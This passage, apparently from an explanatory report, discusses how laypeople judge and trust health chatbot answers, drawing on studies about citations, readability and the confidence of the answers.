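False reassurance also takes longer to correct than a false alarm. Someone who sees a doctor unnecessarily soon learns that nothing is wrong, but someone who stays home may not hear another opinion until the illness gets worse.

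The New Daily argues that a lay reader who sees a neat list of references has little reason to doubt the text above it. This is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result. The closest evidence in the studies described earlier comes from doctors, who favoured OpenEvidence much more strongly for ease of checking when they could see its citations. Laypeople, who have less medical knowledge, might rely on citations more.

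There is better evidence that laypeople find it hard to judge the answers. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4.0 answered questions with missing information, like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Experts and non-experts both considered an answer correct in 31% of 94 cases, and the two groups agreed with each other only 34% of the time.

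In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbot answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With Gemini, though, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. Both patterns are tentative because there were so few raters, but the first suggests that being easy to read is not a reliable sign of an answer's quality.

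People have some doubts about chatbots' health advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports that people say they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those studies mostly measured what people intended to do, and someone deciding at night whether to go to hospital may have no physician's advice to compare with the chatbot's. In the Oxford study, one participant held back some information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it. Another explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".
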